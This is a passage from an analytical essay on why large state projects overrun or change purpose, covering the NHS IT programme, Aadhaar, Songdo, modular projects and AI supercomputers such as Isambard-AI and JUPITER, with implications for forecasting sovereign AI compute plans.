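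*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) covers 1,355 public-sector projects that were closer in size to national programmes, with an average budget of $130 million. Of these, 18 per cent went over budget by more than a quarter, and the typical project in that group cost 130 per cent more than planned. Each extra year of duration raised the average cost risk by 4.2 percentage points. About a quarter of the projects that used standard software had extreme overruns, compared with 18 per cent of those that built their own. Buyers of a standard package often pay to change it, which may explain the difference.

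Extreme delays were rarer than extreme cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedules for 962 projects. By their fitted curve, about a quarter of projects that ran at least 8 per cent late took at least twice as long as planned, and about 5 per cent took at least four times as long. A forecaster can therefore set limits on a system's opening date more confidently than on its final cost.

### How one fault spreads

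Flyvbjerg and colleagues think extreme overruns come from the connections between components. They compare an IT system to a forest, where a fire started by lightning in one cluster of trees spreads to every cluster that touches it.

To test the idea, they simulated projects with 300 components each, roughly the number of applications that one European investment bank was running. They gave 148 components no connections, 150 components between one and five, one component 25, and one 75. Each component was supposed to cost one unit. In each run the computer picked a component at random and made it overrun by up to 280 units. Every component connected to it then overran by the same amount, and so did the components connected to those.

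If the faulty component costs ten extra units and has no connections, the project costs 310 units instead of 300, an overrun of 3 per cent. If the faulty component is the one with 75 connections, at least 76 components overrun by ten units each, and the project costs at least 1,060 units, or 3.5 times its estimate.

After 5,000 runs, the simulated overruns followed a power law about as steep as the one in the real data. This similarity makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it. The researchers chose to include the two heavily connected components and assumed that faults spread at full strength, although engineers can often contain them. The simulated power law begins at overruns of about 29 times the estimate, compared with twice the estimate in the real data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism on actual projects.

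### Electronic records for every patient in England

Tony Blair's government launched the National Programme for IT in the NHS, England's public health service, in 2002. Its main aim was to give every patient an electronic record that any hospital or family doctor (GP) treating them could open. According to *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, suppliers were to install record systems by the end of 2007 in all NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and in GP practices outside the South. The systems were to be fully working by 2010.

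*The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (Campion-Awwad, Hayton et al., 2014) describes how quickly officials moved. The original idea was to set national standards and let trusts choose their own software, but the Department of Health decided to buy centrally. In July 2002 government reviewers warned that the programme was not ready to start buying. That month the department published a draft specification and allowed comments until the end of August, a period it later admitted was too short. Officials then wrote the final specification without analysing what users needed. In March 2004 Peter Hutton, the programme's senior clinical adviser, warned that the department might have bought a product that would not meet its goals. Officials asked him to consider his position, and he resigned.

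Buying centrally lowered prices, but a low price is of little use if the supplier cannot deliver at that price. *Lessons from the NHS National Programme for IT* estimates that competition saved about £4.5 billion and that the legal fees for sorting out the vague specification were about £30 million.

In 2003 and 2004 the department signed five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion in total, with Accenture, BT, CSC and Fujitsu. Suppliers would generally be paid only for systems that worked. Richard Granger, the programme's director, compared managing them to running a team of huskies, in which the driver shoots a lame dog and feeds it to the others. Accenture set aside $450 million for expected losses, and CSC took over its regions. The department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 after a dispute over the cost of changes that Fujitsu called "new requirements". The department said most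 of them were needed to make Fujitsu's own system fit for purpose. Digital Health's *The husky that came back to bite* (2014) reported that the department would have to pay Fujitsu more than £700 million in damages on a contract originally worth about £1 billion.

By March 2011, more than three years after the first deadline, the suppliers had delivered only a small part of what the department had ordered.

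| Type of organisation | Systems in the original contracts | Still in the contracts, March 2011 | Delivered by March 2011 | Delivered as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute hospital trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 | 11% |
| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 | 36% |
| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 | 63% |
| GP practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 | 24% |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 | 55% |

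Mergers between trusts explain some of the fall in the contracted numbers. Even so, the suppliers met all of the new target for ambulance trusts but barely half of the old one.

In London the department dropped 1,243 GP practices and about half of the hospital systems from its £1,021 million contract, but the price fell by only £73 million, or 7 per cent. The National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records by then was not value for money. The department replied that more than half of England's trusts had received a system, and that it paid suppliers only after a trust confirmed that its system worked.

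Paying on delivery protected taxpayers less than the department suggested, because the department had obligations to suppliers too. CSC's contracts covered 220 trusts, and the department had promised to make 160 available to take the company's record system, Lorenzo. UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013) reports that the department could not keep this promise, which weakened its bargaining position even though CSC was late. The new deal was based on just 22 trusts taking Lorenzo, at a cost of £572 million, or £26 million each. MPs had warned in UK Parliament's *IT in the NHS report* (2009) that taxpayers might have to pay suppliers even if trusts refused the systems.

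The parts of the programme that required less of each hospital went better. Engineers connected every NHS site to a broadband network and gave every hospital trust a system for storing X-rays and scans. The share of X-rays that staff reported on within 48 hours rose from 40 to 75 per cent, according to the department. The online booking service for first hospital appointments also worked, but handled about 52 per cent of referrals instead of the expected 90 per cent.

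In September 2011 the government announced that it would split the programme into separate parts. The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* (2013) gives costs of £7.3 billion and estimated benefits of £3.7 billion by March 2012. Over the life of the systems, the department expected benefits of £10.7 billion and costs of £9.8 billion. About two-thirds of those benefits had yet to be realised, and the costs left out further spending on Lorenzo. Auditors could not compare the benefits with the original promise because the department had never set a full baseline.

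The chair of the Public Accounts Committee, quoted in UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), blamed the attempt to build a "one-size-fits-all system". The record of smaller NHS systems suggests that local purchasing alone would not have been enough. Campion-Awwad and colleagues describe a hospital system, run by seven trusts from 1988, that had saved £3.3 million by 1995 instead of an expected £10.4 million. One historian of NHS computing blamed too many suppliers competing for too few hospitals. A common standard with local choice of software, the original plan in 2002, might have avoided both problems.

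### Aadhaar, a system with one job

India's Aadhaar system gives each resident a random 12-digit number and lets welfare offices and banks check that a person is the number's holder. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the system, collects a name, date of birth, gender, address, photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. A phone number and email address are optional. In the simplest check, the office or bank sends the number with a fingerprint or other detail, and the central database returns yes or no.

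India's government set up UIDAI in January 2009, and the agency issued its first Aadhaar number in September 2010. According to The Weekend Leader's *UIDAI has issued 51 crore Aadhar numbers* (2013), its target was to cover 600 million people by the end of March 2014. In December 2013 it was issuing about 1.1 million numbers a day and had 90 million to go. At that rate it would reach the target in about 82 days, a month early.

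| Date | Numbers issued since 2010 |
|---|---|
| November 2011 | 80 million |
| November 2012 | 230 million |
| December 2013 | 510 million |
| March 2021 | 1.29 billion |
| March 2025 | 1.42 billion |
| May 2026 | 1.45 billion |

The last two totals come from UIDAI's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) and *Enrolment Dashboard* (2026). They include Aadhaar numbers issued to people who have since died, so they overstate how many living people have one. Digital India's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* provides better evidence of use. It reports 2.31 billion checks in November 2025, or about 1.6 for every number issued.

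Enrolment was fast partly because many organisations could do it independently. UIDAI signed up government departments, banks and other bodies as registrars, which could hire agencies to collect the data, so a slow agency in one state did not hold up enrolment in another. UIDAI paid registrars only for each number generated. The NHS programme also paid for results, but checking them required a hospital to judge whether a complicated record system worked, while UIDAI only had to look up whether a number existed.

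Compulsion also helped. Enrolment is voluntary in law, but the government gradually made the number a condition of receiving subsidised food and guaranteed work for the rural poor. Poor Indian families who relied on subsidised food could hardly refuse to enrol, whereas English hospitals could hold out against a record system they did not want.

This is also why critics worry about exclusion. If a fingerprint reader fails to recognise someone, that person may go home without food. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021) found that residents updated their biometric data 30.4 million times in 2018–19. More than 73 per cent were voluntary updates, which residents paid for themselves to correct faulty data. UIDAI had no system for analysing why checks failed. If 1 per cent of checks failed at the volume of November 2025, there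 would be 23 million failures a month, and the total would not show how many people passed on a second try and how many families went without rations.

The auditors also found that UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, about 0.04 per cent of the numbers issued. This figure includes only the duplicates that UIDAI had caught.

Opponents challenged Aadhaar in court on privacy grounds, and in September 2018 India's Supreme Court upheld the law by four votes to one. The majority ruled that Aadhaar did not violate the right to privacy. However, it struck down rules that required people to link the number to bank accounts and mobile phones, and barred UIDAI from keeping records of identity checks for more than six months. It also ruled that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because a check had failed. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let people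 use Aadhaar voluntarily for bank accounts and phones.

Legal safeguards work only if someone enforces them, and the auditors found that UIDAI could not confirm that organisations using its database followed its security rules. UIDAI also did not give the auditors its files on information security. More than 2,500 government schemes now use Aadhaar. The software still has one job, but so many services depend on it that it resembles the component with 75 connections in the simulation by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. A fault in it could spread much further than in 2010.

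### Which pattern do government AI projects follow?

Two official reports from 2025 show governments adopting AI in ways that resemble each of these cases.

In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. One of them extracts information from scientific publications to help contain polio outbreaks. Many separate, narrow tools are closer to Aadhaar than to the NHS programme, because one can fail without stopping the rest. But UIDAI could measure its progress towards a target of 600 million people, while the auditors only counted uses, and a listed use may be a pilot that a few people have tried.

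The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which had also investigated the NHS programme, reported in *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025) that an estimated 28 per cent of central government's IT systems were outdated in 2024, and that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems had no funding for repairs. It found few examples of AI that departments had successfully adopted at scale. These findings are much closer to the NHS pattern, because an AI service that needs records from old systems cannot work properly until someone repairs or replaces those systems.

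Suppose each system a service draws on has a 28 per cent chance of being outdated, independently of the others. A service that needs data from one system then has a 72 per cent chance of avoiding outdated systems, while a service that needs data from eight has about a 7 per cent chance (0.72 to the power of 8). A tool that answers questions from published tax rules is therefore much less risky than an assistant that reads each citizen's tax, health and benefit records, even if both use the same model.

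In January 2025 the British government estimated that fully digitising public services could save £45 billion a year. This figure is also hard to check, because it describes potential savings and is not a target with a deadline.

Errors by narrow AI tools can still harm people. If an office uses one to screen a million benefit claims and it wrongly flags 2 per cent of them, 20,000 people could lose money they are owed. India's Supreme Court required that people have another way to prove their identity when an Aadhaar check fails. A benefits office could similarly have staff review every flagged claim before stopping a payment, and record the reason for any error the tool made.

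## Projects that are built but serve another purpose

Many state projects lose their original use through goal substitution, in which the builders finish the structure, the promised users stay away, and the government redefines the project around whoever comes instead. Abu Dhabi planned a zero-carbon city at Masdar and got a business district, and NEOM's managers have turned from housing 1.5 million people to hosting data centres. By contrast, India has added thousands of uses to Aadhaar but still uses it to identify people.

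Accepting other users is often sensible. Suppose a state spends $300 million on an office district for foreign software firms, and the district costs $20 million a year to run. Foreign firms rent a fifth of the space for $6 million a year. If the state keeps the rest empty for them, it loses $14 million a year. If local insurers and law firms rent another three-fifths at the same price, income rises to $24 million and the district makes a $4 million surplus. The $300 million is already spent, so the state should take the tenants. But the local firms would probably have rented offices elsewhere in the country, so the state has paid to relocate existing businesses instead of creating the new industry it wanted.

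### Songdo's changing plans

Songdo is a South Korean city on land reclaimed from the sea at Incheon, about 50 kilometres from Seoul. Its purpose had changed twice before construction began. *Smart City Songdo?* (Peyrard and Gelézeau, 2020) traces the city to President Roh Tae-woo's 1988 plan to build two million homes in five years, which would have made it an ordinary new town. In the 1990s, according to Euromoney's *New Songdo*, planners imagined a technology and media city that would make the country a centre for research. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 ended that plan.

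The crisis also led to a new plan for the project. South Korea had to accept more foreign investment, even in property, as a condition of its rescue by the International Monetary Fund. In 2001 the project returned as part of a planned free economic zone that would compete with Hong Kong and Singapore for international business. The government created the Incheon Free Economic Zone (IFEZ) in 2003. It covers Songdo and two other districts, Yeongjong and Cheongna.

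The state hired Gale International, an American property company, to build Songdo's business district. *Songdo City* (Jung, 2024), a paper for the Charter Cities Institute, a non-profit that promotes new cities, describes the deal. Gale formed a partnership with the construction arm of POSCO, South Korea's largest steelmaker. The public side would reclaim the land and provide roads, bridges and subway lines. The partnership would buy the land, draw up the master plan and build the district, and Gale promised to bring in more than $6 billion of foreign investment. Work began in 2005.

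Songdo is usually said to cost $40 billion. Jung takes that figure from a 2010 article in The Economist, so it began as a forecast. IFEZ puts Songdo's project cost at 21.5 trillion won, or roughly $15.6 billion at the August 2026 exchange rate. It describes the total for its three districts as the cost of infrastructure, so the $40 billion figure probably includes private buildings.

### From foreign firms to Korean families

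The 2008 financial crisis cut foreign investment and left some plots without a builder. *The Ubiquitous-Eco-City of Songdo* (Mullins, 2017) describes how the authority and its developers turned to domestic buyers. Ordinary Korean apartment blocks went up where other plans had failed. POSCO encouraged its employees to move in. The homes were still expensive, at about 15 times the average annual household income in 2009, so the new residents were mostly well-off.

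But foreign demand had been weak before the crash. In a 2007 survey that Jung cites, half of the companies considering a move to Songdo said the greatest obstacles were high costs and inadequate incentives. Land cost four times as much as in Shanghai, and labour seven times as much. Koreans, by contrast, had bought all of the first apartment block within five days, raising $1 billion. The crash sped up a change that a forecaster could have predicted in 2007 by comparing foreign and Korean demand.

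Songdo also got less support from later presidents, who wanted growth away from Seoul. When Gale failed to bring in the agreed investment, the government fined the partnership and bought back plots. It also capped apartment prices, which reduced the developer's profit. POSCO eventually forced the sale of Gale's stake, and the two companies went to court. Gale was partly right to blame the recession and the government's wavering, but neither explains the survey answers from 2007.

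The families who moved to Songdo had different needs from the executives it was planned for. They wanted Korean restaurants, childcare and private tutoring. Many commuted to Seoul, which took one and a half to two hours by metro, so planners narrowed the bike lanes to widen the roads. The government also relaxed its limit on the number of Korean pupils in the city's international schools.

### What became of the sensor network

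Planners had promised a "ubiquitous city", in which a computer network would connect homes, offices, traffic and health care. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, was to build the network and run services on it. But much of the housing was in ordinary apartment blocks, built after 2008, that were not connected to Cisco's system.

Most of what remains is a system for managing the city. It controls traffic signals, monitors the weather, and alerts the police to what its operators class as "abnormal actions and sounds". Pipes under the streets carry rubbish to a central plant, but the public bins open only with a resident's key. An official told Mullins that most people forget theirs, and rubbish piles up beside the bins.

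Peyrard and Gelézeau, who did fieldwork in Songdo between 2014 and 2020, found it hardly smarter than any other modern city. Its residents lead digital lives mainly because South Koreans everywhere do so on their phones. The ITU, the United Nations' telecoms agency, gives a more favourable account in *Autonomous urban systems in Songdo, Republic of Korea* (2026), which describes automated buildings, buses and waste collection and reports substantial gains. Both accounts can be right, since such systems can work well without changing how people live.

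### Which area does each target cover?

Published population targets for Songdo range from 70,000 to 500,000, largely because they cover different areas. The business district that Gale was to build takes up nearly 1,500 acres, or about 11 per cent of Songdo, and Songdo takes up about 44 per cent of the free economic zone.

The 300,000 figure counts commuters. fDi Intelligence's *Will free zones bring a better balance to South Korea's economy* gives Gale's estimate for the business district in 2018 as 70,000 residents and 300,000 commuters. The 500,000 figure covers the whole zone. Site Selection's *Ports and Free Trade Zones*, an advertising supplement from 2006, projected almost 500,000 people across the three districts, and IFEZ now plans for 543,653. Jung compares Songdo alone with the 500,000 target, which makes its shortfall look far worse than it was. Songdo's own target was about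 250,000 residents by 2020.

| Target | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 residents by 2020 | Songdo | About 70,000 in 2016, 152,310 in 2019, nearly 200,000 in 2024 |
| Almost 500,000 residents by 2020 | Whole zone | 207,188 in May 2014 |
| More than $6 billion of foreign investment | Gale's project | Fell short, and the government imposed fines |
| $27.6 billion of foreign investment by 2020 | Whole zone | About $16 billion by 2023 |
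| Completion by 2020 | Whole zone | Songdo's project period now runs to 2030 |

The investment figures are misleading in the same way. Jung writes that the zone's $16 billion far surpassed an initial goal of $6 billion, but Gale had promised the $6 billion for its own project. Three years after the deadline, $16 billion was 58 per cent of the zone's target, which The Korea Times (2011) reported. The 2014 population count comes from the British Council's *International Education Hub in Songdo* (2014), which also found only 1,584 foreigners living in Songdo.

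Gale first aimed to finish the business district by about 2015. By then the convention centre, the central park and the international school were open, but Songdo had less than a third of its planned residents. The date for the wider plan moved from 2020 to 2022, and IFEZ's *Development Plan* now gives 2030. IFEZ described Songdo as 84.7 per cent developed in 2018, according to The Korea Times (2018), but its *Songdo International City* later put the city's development projects at 75.4 per cent. The two percentages may measure different things, but a plan that keeps adding land can also become less complete even as construction continues.

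### Success by whose target?

Jung calls Songdo "arguably the most successful and technologically advanced smart city" in the world, though the evidence is mostly about growth. Tidal flats became a city of nearly 200,000 people in about 20 years, and the city developed its own biotechnology industry. Incheon Metropolitan City's *Songdo's biopharmaceutical production capacity surges* (2026) reports that the city's plants could produce 50,000 litres in 2010, 330,000 in 2015 and 1.035 million in 2025. By 2022 the industry employed 10,000 people. Biotechnology was among the zone's original aims, so this part of Songdo succeeded by those aims as well as the later ones, although Korean companies made much of the investment.

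The government is also satisfied with the Incheon zone. 조 (2026) reports in *인천경제청, 경제자유구역 성과평가 8년 연속 S등급 쾌거* that the trade ministry gave it the top grade for the eighth year running. None of the country's other eight zones has matched that record. But the grades rank zones against each other, so they are weak evidence of whether any zone kept its promises.

Critics say Songdo has not become the promised international city. Foreigners made up 2.3 per cent of its residents in 2019. In Incheon as a whole the share is now 5.7 per cent, according to Lee (2026), in *Foreign residents in Incheon step beyond high-rises to explore nearby islands*, so Songdo, though meant for foreigners, has probably attracted proportionally fewer of them than the old city around it. Mullins concludes that the planners built a rigid system for one kind of resident, which then served another kind badly and excluded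 people on lower incomes. The low-carbon promise is harder to judge because Songdo's green certificates rest on predicted energy use, but one study that Jung cites found that its residents used more electricity and water than the average South Korean.

Jung and the critics agree on most of the facts, but Jung asks whether a new city can grow, while the critics ask whether South Korea got the city it had announced. Jung's question is fair for a government considering a similar project, but only if that government would be content with expensive housing and a drug industry. Even then, it would need to know how much of this development would have happened elsewhere without Songdo. Jung concedes that the nine zones compete for similar industries, and some firms may have chosen Songdo over another Korean site.

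Songdo has largely become what Roh first wanted, homes for Koreans near Seoul. KPF's *New Songdo City*, a page by the city's architects, now describes the development as a place for the capital's growing population. The conversion is still going on. 이데일리's *송도 상업용지, 상가→오피스텔 용도 변경…주민 "환경 악화" 반발* (2026) reports that in August 2026 residents were preparing a lawsuit because the authority had let developers replace planned shops with officetels, small units that can serve as homes or offices.

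The foreign universities share a campus that has grown from 46 students in 2012 to more than 4,500. It too is changing purpose, from recruiting foreign universities to serving local industry, according to Jung's (2026) interview with its chief executive, *Incheon Global Campus aims to become engine of regional innovation*. It hopes that 40 per cent of its students will be international by 2030. Stanford University's research centre there, which opened in 2021 to study smart cities, is closing after receiving 17 billion won ($12.3 million) in public support, and Stanford keeps the intellectual property (The Korea Times, *$12.3 million in Korean taxpayers' money wasted on Stanford Center Korea*, 2026).

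### Sovereign sites with other users

An AI data centre can change purpose much faster than a city, because a new tenant needs only a contract and a network connection. Suppose a government builds a centre and promises that domestic users will take 60 per cent of its computing time. They take only 20 per cent, and the operator rents another 70 per cent to a foreign AI company. The operator can then truthfully report that the centre is 90 per cent full, even though domestic use is a third of what the government promised.

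Whether the centre is still sovereign depends on what the government wanted from it. If it wanted cheap computing for its own researchers, it has fallen 40 percentage points short. If it wanted a reserve for emergencies, the terms of the lease matter more than the tenant's nationality. If the government can take back half the accelerators at 30 days' notice, it has a reserve that a foreign company is helping to pay for. But if it has leased out 70 per cent for ten years without that right, it can't use that share in an emergency.

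Domestic use is also hard to measure. If an American cloud company rents half the hours and resells half of those to local hospitals, foreign use is 50 per cent by contract but 25 per cent by final customer, so an operator can choose whichever figure looks better.

A computing site can also end up doing a different kind of work from the one it was built for. Training a model can keep thousands of accelerators working together for weeks, so a training site needs a fast, expensive network connecting all of them. Inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests, can usually work with small groups of accelerators. If a government spends $60 million on a training network, then abandons its national model and uses the site to run an open-weight one, most of that money is wasted. Yet the site might help far more people by answering questions for tax offices and clinics than by training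 a model that few people would have used.

### How the wording decides the forecast

Imagine that someone in 2005 had asked forecasters whether Songdo would succeed. The answer would have depended on what the judge later counted.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will Songdo have 100,000 residents by the end of 2020? | Yes |
| Will Songdo have 250,000 residents by the end of 2020? | No |
| Will foreigners be at least a tenth of its residents in 2019? | No |
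| Will the zone attract $27.6 billion of foreign investment by 2020? | No |
| Will the trade ministry give the zone its top grade for 2025? | Yes |

The wording of the question also affects who looks like a good forecaster. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave Songdo a 20 per cent chance of success scores 0.04 if success depends on the number of foreign residents, a test Songdo fails, and 0.64 if it depends on whether 100,000 people live there, a test it passes.

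Redefining a project's success after it is built distorts base rates. Suppose that of 20 technology cities, three met their original targets, eight filled up with other users and nine stayed mostly empty. The success rate is 15 per cent by the original targets and 55 per cent if any busy city counts. A forecaster who uses the 55 per cent to estimate whether a new city will meet its stated targets will be far too optimistic.

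A question about the invented data centre should therefore name the users, the quantity, the period and the evidence. An example is "In 2030, will organisations based in the country, counted by final customer, use at least 60 per cent of the centre's accelerator-hours, according to the operator's published records?" The question should keep the original promise as its test even if ministers later rename the project. It also needs a rule for missing records, because an operator that has missed its target has a reason to publish nothing. If the judge discards every question without data, failures will be more likely than successes to drop out of the record.

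## What governments have delivered, and why

Most of the failures so far were cities and large software systems, and a supporter of national AI plans can fairly object that a data centre is neither. A data centre consists of thousands of nearly identical units, so engineers can install a rack of accelerators, test it and put it to work before they install the next. Users connect remotely, so the first rack can be useful without anyone moving house or waiting for a school to open, whereas Konza's first tenants needed neighbours.

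Building in stages also limits the damage when money runs out. A bridge with a budget of $1 billion that lost its funding after $400 million would carry no traffic. A data centre with the same budget and the same cut could still provide 30 per cent of its planned computing. If its site and substation cost $100 million and each of its ten halls cost $90 million, the remaining $300 million would pay for three working halls and part of a fourth.

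### Projects built from repeated parts

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, in which Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare 11,011 projects of 23 types. A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on each other but little on the parts of other units, so a fault tends to stay inside it. A modular native is a building block that was modular from the start, such as a solar cell. Repeated cells make a panel, repeated panels an array, and repeated arrays a solar farm.

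| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

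Flyvbjerg and colleagues class the first four types as modular natives. These overran by 12 per cent on average, compared with 54 per cent for the other 19 types. Extreme overruns were also rarer among modular natives. In the curves fitted to projects that went over budget, about 16 per cent of the modular natives that exceed a given ratio of actual to estimated cost also exceed twice that ratio, compared with 51 per cent of the others.

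The paper ranks 23 project types, but data centres are not among them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention them only as an inherently modular technology, like batteries, on which they would like data. Data centres combine buildings, IT and electrical work, so they could fall almost anywhere in the table.

The comparison is also weaker than the two averages make it look. Flyvbjerg and colleagues ranked all 23 project types before grouping the four with the smallest overruns as modular natives, so that group was bound to have a lower average than the rest. Pipelines make up 71 per cent of the modular group, and they did almost exactly as well as roads, which are in the other group. IT projects make up more than half of the other group, and without them its average overrun falls from 54 to 33 per cent, which halves the gap. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to measure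 how modular a project is, and they ask other researchers to repeat the test with better data.

It matters more for AI plans that these figures cover only cost, and only from the final investment decision. Electricity transmission comes second in the table, but a power line may cost close to what its planners expected and still be finished too late for the data centre it was meant to supply.

### Is it modularity or China?

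Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that China dominates solar panels, batteries and electric cars because it understands modularity better than other countries. The causation could run the other way, since China's enormous factories may have made these products so cheap that projects using them stay on budget.

The sample has only 141 Chinese projects, too few to explain the gap directly. Even if all 141 were modular natives and finished on budget, the remaining 471 natives would still have an average overrun of 16 per cent. Cheap Chinese parts could have helped projects elsewhere, though. If a developer budgets $100 million for a solar farm, including $40 million for panels, and panel prices fall by a fifth before the order, the developer saves $8 million, enough to offset a 13 per cent overrun on everything else. This may account for part of solar power's excellent result, but it is a poor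 explanation for pipelines, which dominate the group.

China builds roads and railways on a larger scale than any other country. In 2016 Atif Ansar, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found that 95 Chinese road and rail projects cost about 30 per cent more than planned on average, no better than the worldwide figures for roads and rail. Scale alone does not seem to keep a project on budget, so modularity remains the more plausible explanation, although the paper does not prove it.

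### China's high-speed railways

China overspent on individual high-speed rail lines but still met its national target. In 2004 the government planned 12,000 kilometres of passenger-only railway by 2020, and in 2008 it raised the target to 16,000. By 2016 it had passed that target and set a new one of 30,000 kilometres for 2020. At the end of 2020 the country had about 37,900 kilometres. The first plan counted some of those lines separately, but the total is more than three times the original target, so the government clearly met it.

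China's high-speed rail network was expensive. The World Bank estimated in 2019 that the lines cost $17 million to $21 million per kilometre, about two-thirds of the cost in other countries. At those prices, 37,900 kilometres would cost $640 billion to $800 billion. The national railway company owes about 6 trillion yuan (roughly $850 billion), some of it for ordinary lines. The World Bank estimated an economic return of 8 per cent a year for the lines open in 2015. Lines built since then serve smaller cities and probably have a lower return.

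It helped that much of the track runs on viaducts, which contractors assembled from standard concrete beams cast in yards beside the route. Passengers were already crowding the old lines, so the first new ones, between big cities, had customers from the start. The state also owned the railway, controlled the land and kept paying for 16 years. The rapid expansion was expensive and also compromised safety. In 2011 a collision near Wenzhou killed 40 people, and the government then slowed its trains and suspended approvals for new lines.

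### Isambard-AI

Britain's Isambard-AI is a much smaller project, but a closer comparison for sovereign compute. In July 2023 officials asked supercomputer centres whether any could house a large AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol could, because it had already found a site with up to 5 megawatts of power for another computer, Isambard 3. Bristol proposed 3,000 accelerators, the government asked for as many as the 5 megawatts could power, and the manufacturer, HPE, fitted in 5,448 (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024, *Isambard-AI*).

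The university signed the contract in mid-October 2023. It chose a modular data centre, delivered by truck in factory-made sections, and put it in a science park's car park. Planning permission took eight weeks there, whereas it would have taken six months or more in the city centre. The first sections arrived on 11 March 2024. Workers assembled them in 24 hours, and by 26 March all of the first 168 accelerators had passed their tests.

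McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the full Isambard-AI system to be in production by the end of 2024. It launched on 17 July 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*, more than six months late. The delay counts as a stall under the strict definition, although Isambard-AI took 21 months from contract to launch and supercomputers often take three to five years from funding to deployment, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025). The first 168 accelerators took five months from the contract and the other 5,280 took another 16, so the early success was a poor guide to the rest of the schedule.

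Costs stayed close to the forecast. In April 2024 McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected to spend more than £200 million on the machine and its building, and more than £300 million including five or six years of operation. TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* gives final figures of £225 million to build and £75 million to run for five years. If every accelerator were busy for all five years, the £300 million total would be about £1.26 per accelerator-hour.

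The accelerators help explain why the project stayed within budget. At roughly £25,000 each, the price that McIntosh-Smith gives, they account for £136 million, or 61 per cent of the cost of building the machine. If everything else had gone over budget by 58 per cent, the average overrun for buildings, the whole project would have overrun by 23 per cent. A government can buy chips at a price fixed in a contract, so when they make up a large share of the cost, overruns elsewhere have less effect on the total.

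Isambard-AI had attracted close to 4,000 users by its first anniversary, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. Every call for access had drawn more requests than the machine could meet. One team was waiting to use it before the official opening, to train models for Welsh, Cornish and other British languages. The university is describing its own project, but this demand is good evidence that the machine is being used.

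### JUPITER

Europe's JUPITER had a larger budget and a less realistic first completion date. In December 2022, the European Commission's *Hosting agreement signed for Europe’s first exascale Supercomputer* (2022) promised that the machine would be fully installed at Jülich, in western Germany, in 2023. It would perform a billion billion calculations a second (one exaflop) and cost at most €500 million. But officials did not open the tender until January 2023 or sign a contract until October, when EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023) said installation would start in early 2024. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Europe’s Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* (2023) gave 2024 as the new launch date.

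The German chancellor inaugurated JUPITER on 5 September 2025, about 20 months after the first deadline. EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025) lists about 24,000 accelerators. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*, an entry in the standard supercomputer ranking, gives its measured speed as exactly one exaflop. The Commission had also expected JUPITER to put Europe first in the world, but it ranked fourth at its inauguration and fifth by November 2026.

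Installing the computer took about five of the 39 months between the choice of site and the inauguration. Forschungszentrum Jülich dates the choice to June 2022 and the installation to between January and May 2025. The tender, the contracts and the modular building took up most of the remaining time. Repeated parts can shorten the installation of a computer but do little to shorten a public tender.

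The budget seems to have held, as the German research minister still gave the total as €500 million at the inauguration, according to insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025). The manufacturers' contract was worth €273 million. heise online's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated* reports that the total also covers the data centre, electricity and operation.

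The second section, meant to show European independence, did much worse. It was to use Rhea, a processor designed by the French company SiPearl. As late as mid-2024, EuroHPC JU planned more than 1,300 nodes, each a separate computer, with Rhea chips. SiPearl was five years late, according to heise online's *Europe's "most complex server processor" is running* (2026). Rißka, in *Deutscher Supercomputer*, reports that only 162 nodes will now use Rhea, about an eighth of the plan. Another 582 will use chips from the American company AMD, and the whole section should be complete in 2027.

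Modularity clearly helped JUPITER. The Rhea section would have supplied only about half a per cent of its speed, and the accelerators could start running without it. Masdar's planners, by contrast, had designed the whole city around the pods. But a modular design also makes it easy to replace a European part with a foreign one, so a machine can reach its target speed without meeting its sovereignty target.

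Modular machines can also be delayed. RWTH Aachen University first planned to open its CLAIX-2025 cluster in 2025. According to RWTH Aachen (2026), the date moved to the end of April 2026 and then to a phased start from the end of June, while the university and its suppliers worked through acceptance tests. Racks that work separately may still fail to work together, and those faults appear only when most of the equipment is in place.

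### IndiaAI and Stargate UAE

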